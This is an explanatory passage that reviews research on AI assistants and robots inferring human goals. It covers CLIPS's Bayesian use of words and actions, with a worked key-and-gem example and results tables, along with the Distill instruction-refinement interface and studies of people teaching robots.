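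The agent could use such a rule only because it could already recognise yellow. Park and colleagues had trained its colour detectors on a few examples before the main tasks. If the person and the agent disagreed about which shades count as yellow, that could affect every dump truck the agent built. The researchers also gave the agent the exact outline and position of every part and kept the conversation to a fixed protocol.

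### Combining words with actions

An agent that can see what a person is doing may be able to resolve an unclear request without asking for labels or corrections. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a system that treats a person's words and actions as evidence about the same goal. In one of the paper's household scenarios, someone puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request doesn't give a number, but the plates suggest three of each.

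Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, had developed a forerunner for an outside observer watching a person and a robot work together. The basic calculation for an assistant, leaving out some of the details in CLIPS, is

P(g | u, a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) · P(u | g) · P(a₁ | g) · … · P(aₜ | g)

Here g is a possible goal, u is what the person said and a₁ to aₜ are the person's actions. P(g) is the probability of the goal before any evidence. ∝ means "is proportional to", so the assistant calculates the right-hand side for every goal and then scales the results to add up to 1.

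To get P(a | g), a planner estimates how much effort each action would take for someone pursuing goal g. Actions that take less effort are more probable, but the model allows for people sometimes choosing actions that aren't the best. To get P(u | g), the program makes a joint plan for the person and the assistant, picks out important steps such as handing over a key, and writes some of them as a formal command. A language model then estimates how likely the person would be to express that command in the words they used.

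Most of the tests took place in a grid world where a person wants one of several gems and needs coloured keys to open the doors in the way. Suppose there are three gems, and each is equally likely at first to be the one the person wants. One red key is on the way to the yellow gem and another is on the way to the blue gem, while the green gem needs an orange key. The person says "Can you pass me the red key?" and takes one step to the left. The probabilities in the second and third columns are invented.

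| Goal | Probability of the request | Probability of the step | Product | Probability of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.120 | 72% |
| Blue gem | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.040 | 24% |
| Green gem | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.006 | 4% |

The products add up to 0.166, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The request alone would leave the yellow and blue gems tied at 49 per cent each, while the step alone would leave yellow and green tied at 43 per cent. Together they clearly favour yellow, and a second step to the left with the same probabilities would raise yellow's probability to 86 per cent.

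The assistant acts without waiting to be certain of the person's goal. It chooses the action with the lowest remaining cost, averaged over the possible goals and weighted by their probabilities. In one test problem, the person asks it to unlock a red door when there are two, and it unlocks the one that leads to both gems the person might want.

CLIPS does not use the assistant's own actions as evidence of the person's goal, because an assistant that did so might infer from its own inactivity that the goal required no help. The 2023 version could reasonably learn from both partners' actions because it was an outside observer.

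Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in the gem world and 25 in a simulated household. They compared it with versions that used only words or only actions, and with a literal listener, which used a language model to interpret the request without considering the person's goal. They also tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, by giving it the rules and a picture of each gem problem. In the table, "correct help" is the share of chosen actions, such as picking up a particular key, that were part of the best way to help.

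| Method | Probability given to the true goal, gems | Correct help, gems | Probability given to the true goal, household | Correct help, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 0.63 | 87% |
| Words only | 0.55 | 90% | 0.37 | 59% |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 0.25 | 61% |
| Literal listener (better version) | – | 65% | – | 64% |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% | – | – |
| People | 0.67 | 83% | – | – |

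The human figures come from 100 participants who judged the gem problems. In the gem world, reaching the goal took 26 to 68 per cent more steps with the methods that ignored part of the evidence than with CLIPS. In the household, it took 30 to 48 per cent more.

Adding actions to words produced a large gain in the household. In the gem world, the difference between 90 and 97 per cent correct help is within the margin of error, but the improvement in identifying the goal is clearer.

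CLIPS had considerable advantages. It was given the rules, the position of every object and the full list of possible goals, and the researchers designed the problems to include requests that were ambiguous without context. GPT-4V had to infer the layout from a picture, and its score is a poor guide to what current models can do. The comparison with the literal listener is more informative, because that method also had the symbolic description of the scene. Its low score shows that the words alone often did not identify the object the person meant.

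### When the speaker doesn't fit the model

CLIPS handles ambiguous requests well if its assumptions about how people speak are right. But suppose the person calls the orange key "red" and wants the green gem. This speaker is as likely to make the request when they want the green gem as when they want one of the others, so the probability of the request given that goal should be 0.20 instead of 0.01. The correct calculation would give yellow and green 43 per cent each. The assistant instead gives green 4 per cent and rates yellow 20 times as likely.

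The person's later actions can correct the mistake. If the person now takes a different path, and each step is three times as likely for someone who wants the green gem as for someone who wants the yellow one, green becomes more likely than yellow after three steps. If the language model had given the request a probability of 0.001, this would take five steps. If it had given zero, no number of steps would be enough. A person who just waits for the key provides little evidence to correct the error, and the assistant will probably fetch the wrong key.

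The calculation shows why it helps if the language model never rules out a phrase completely, since the person's behaviour can then outweigh the wording. But even if the assistant recovers, it learns only which gem the person wants this time. CLIPS doesn't update the assistant's assumptions about what this person calls "red", so the next request will mislead it in the same way.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did not vary the speaker's vocabulary in their main experiments. The assistant also fixed its beliefs before it began to help, so these tests could not show whether it could recover from a misreading. It then helped a simulated person, a program that followed a joint plan like the one CLIPS assumes.

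Real people may depart from the model in other ways. Ying and colleagues treat the person and the robot as a single mind with a shared plan, to avoid modelling what each believes about the other. They acknowledge that this leaves it unclear why the person would need to say anything. They also leave out the possibility that the speaker chooses words in order to teach. Milli and Dragan found that a robot that expected deliberate teaching did worse with real people than a literal one, which is a reason to test such assumptions before relying on them.

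An assistant could also ask when it is unsure, as the robot in *Expectation Alignment* does, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest this as a next step. Asking would help most if the assistant knew it was unsure, but in the orange key example it is confidently wrong.

### Refining a request before the robot starts

A system can help people work out what they mean rather than infer it for them. *Distill* (Li and Porfirio, 2026) tested a web interface that takes people through five stages before a robot begins a task. People first describe the task in their own words, then build a list of steps from the robot's actions, such as "move to the pharmacy" and "grab the ibuprofen".

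The program then removes steps that the robot would take anyway. If the list ends with delivering ibuprofen to a patient, the robot doesn't need to be told to fetch it first. The person can restore any step that matters to them. For each remaining step, they say whether they want that particular action or only its result. Finally, they say which steps the robot may do in any order.

Extra steps in an instruction can cause trouble when the situation changes. Suppose a nurse tells a robot to collect medication, go to room 1201 and hand the medication to the patient. If the robot meets the patient in the corridor, it may still walk to the empty room and come back, because "go to room 1201" was part of the instruction.

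Li and Porfirio recruited 61 people online. About half had to use the robot to get ibuprofen to a patient and an X-ray file to a doctor in a simulated hospital. The others chose their own tasks. In the analysed sessions, the program and the users' own changes together shortened the average list from 9.5 steps to 3.9 in the first group and from 5.9 to 3.2 in the second.

The robot also did less unnecessary work. When the researchers moved objects around the hospital, plans made from the fully refined lists were shorter than those made from the original lists, by 29 per cent in the first group and 17 per cent in the second. Most of the improvement came from removing steps.

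Shorter lists do not necessarily mean the robot understood people better. In the first group, where the researchers knew the right answer, only 21 of 28 people produced a list that achieved both results, and the later stages did not raise that number. The program can remove an unnecessary step, but it cannot detect that someone forgot to mention the X-ray file.

Some people also wanted to keep steps that the program had removed as unnecessary. Among those who chose their own tasks, 40 per cent restored at least one. A participant in the other group said that "the procedure is more important than the end result for me". A robot that produced the right result by different steps would not have done what this person meant.

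Even everyday words for order were unreliable. Of the people who chose their own tasks, 22 used at least one word such as "then", which suggests a sequence, or "and", which suggests that order doesn't matter. Only 13 later arranged any of the steps to match. The other nine may have used the words loosely, and a robot that took them literally could have misjudged the order they wanted.

The interface still requires people to use the robot's symbols. One participant complained that the available actions could not describe the task they had in mind. The five stages can clarify which of the robot's actions a person wants, but they can't add a missing action.

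### How much work falls to the person?

The methods differ in how much effort they require and when people have to make it.

| Method | What the person has to do | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections during a task | Watch the robot and speak up when it goes wrong | After every mistake |
| Labelled examples, as in PRESCA | Explain how concepts depend on each other and answer 303 to 382 questions | Once for each new concept |
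| Conversation while assembling trucks | Name parts, demonstrate joins and state rules | Whenever a gap in the agent's knowledge appears |
| Inference from words and actions | Speak and act as usual | No extra work unless the agent gets it wrong |
| Refining the request in five stages | Build and edit a list of steps | Before every task |

Corrections take the least effort when a preference rarely comes up. If answering one of PRESCA's questions takes as long as making one correction, answering 303 questions takes as long as correcting the same mistake once a day for ten months. Labelling is easier to justify if many people share the concept, or if a single mistake would do real damage, such as breaking a vase, that a correction often comes too late to prevent.

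Inference requires the least effort from the user, but someone has to supply the list of goals and the models of how people plan and speak. If those models are wrong, the user may have no easy way to find out why the robot keeps bringing the wrong key.

The number of questions also understates the burden on real teachers. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a puzzle similar to Sudoku. In each of up to 25 rounds, the person showed the robot three tokens. They could use three blue tokens to teach "blue", for instance, or three tokens of different shapes to teach the rule that no shape may appear twice in a row or column. The person also typed what they were trying to teach, but the robot did not receive this text.

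One group got feedback on whether the robot had learned what they meant to teach, and reached 81 per cent of the maximum score. A second group found out only whether the robot had learned something, and reached 73 per cent. A third group got no such feedback and reached 68 per cent. The difference between the first two groups was only just statistically significant in a one-sided test, so it needs confirming.

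Participants in all three groups said they had felt frustrated, with average agreement between 4.3 and 4.6 on a five-point scale. Most did not think they knew which tokens the robot learned from. Feedback about their intentions improved their teaching but did not make them feel they understood the robot better. PRESCA removes part of this difficulty by choosing the examples for its users, but they would still have to label several hundred images correctly.
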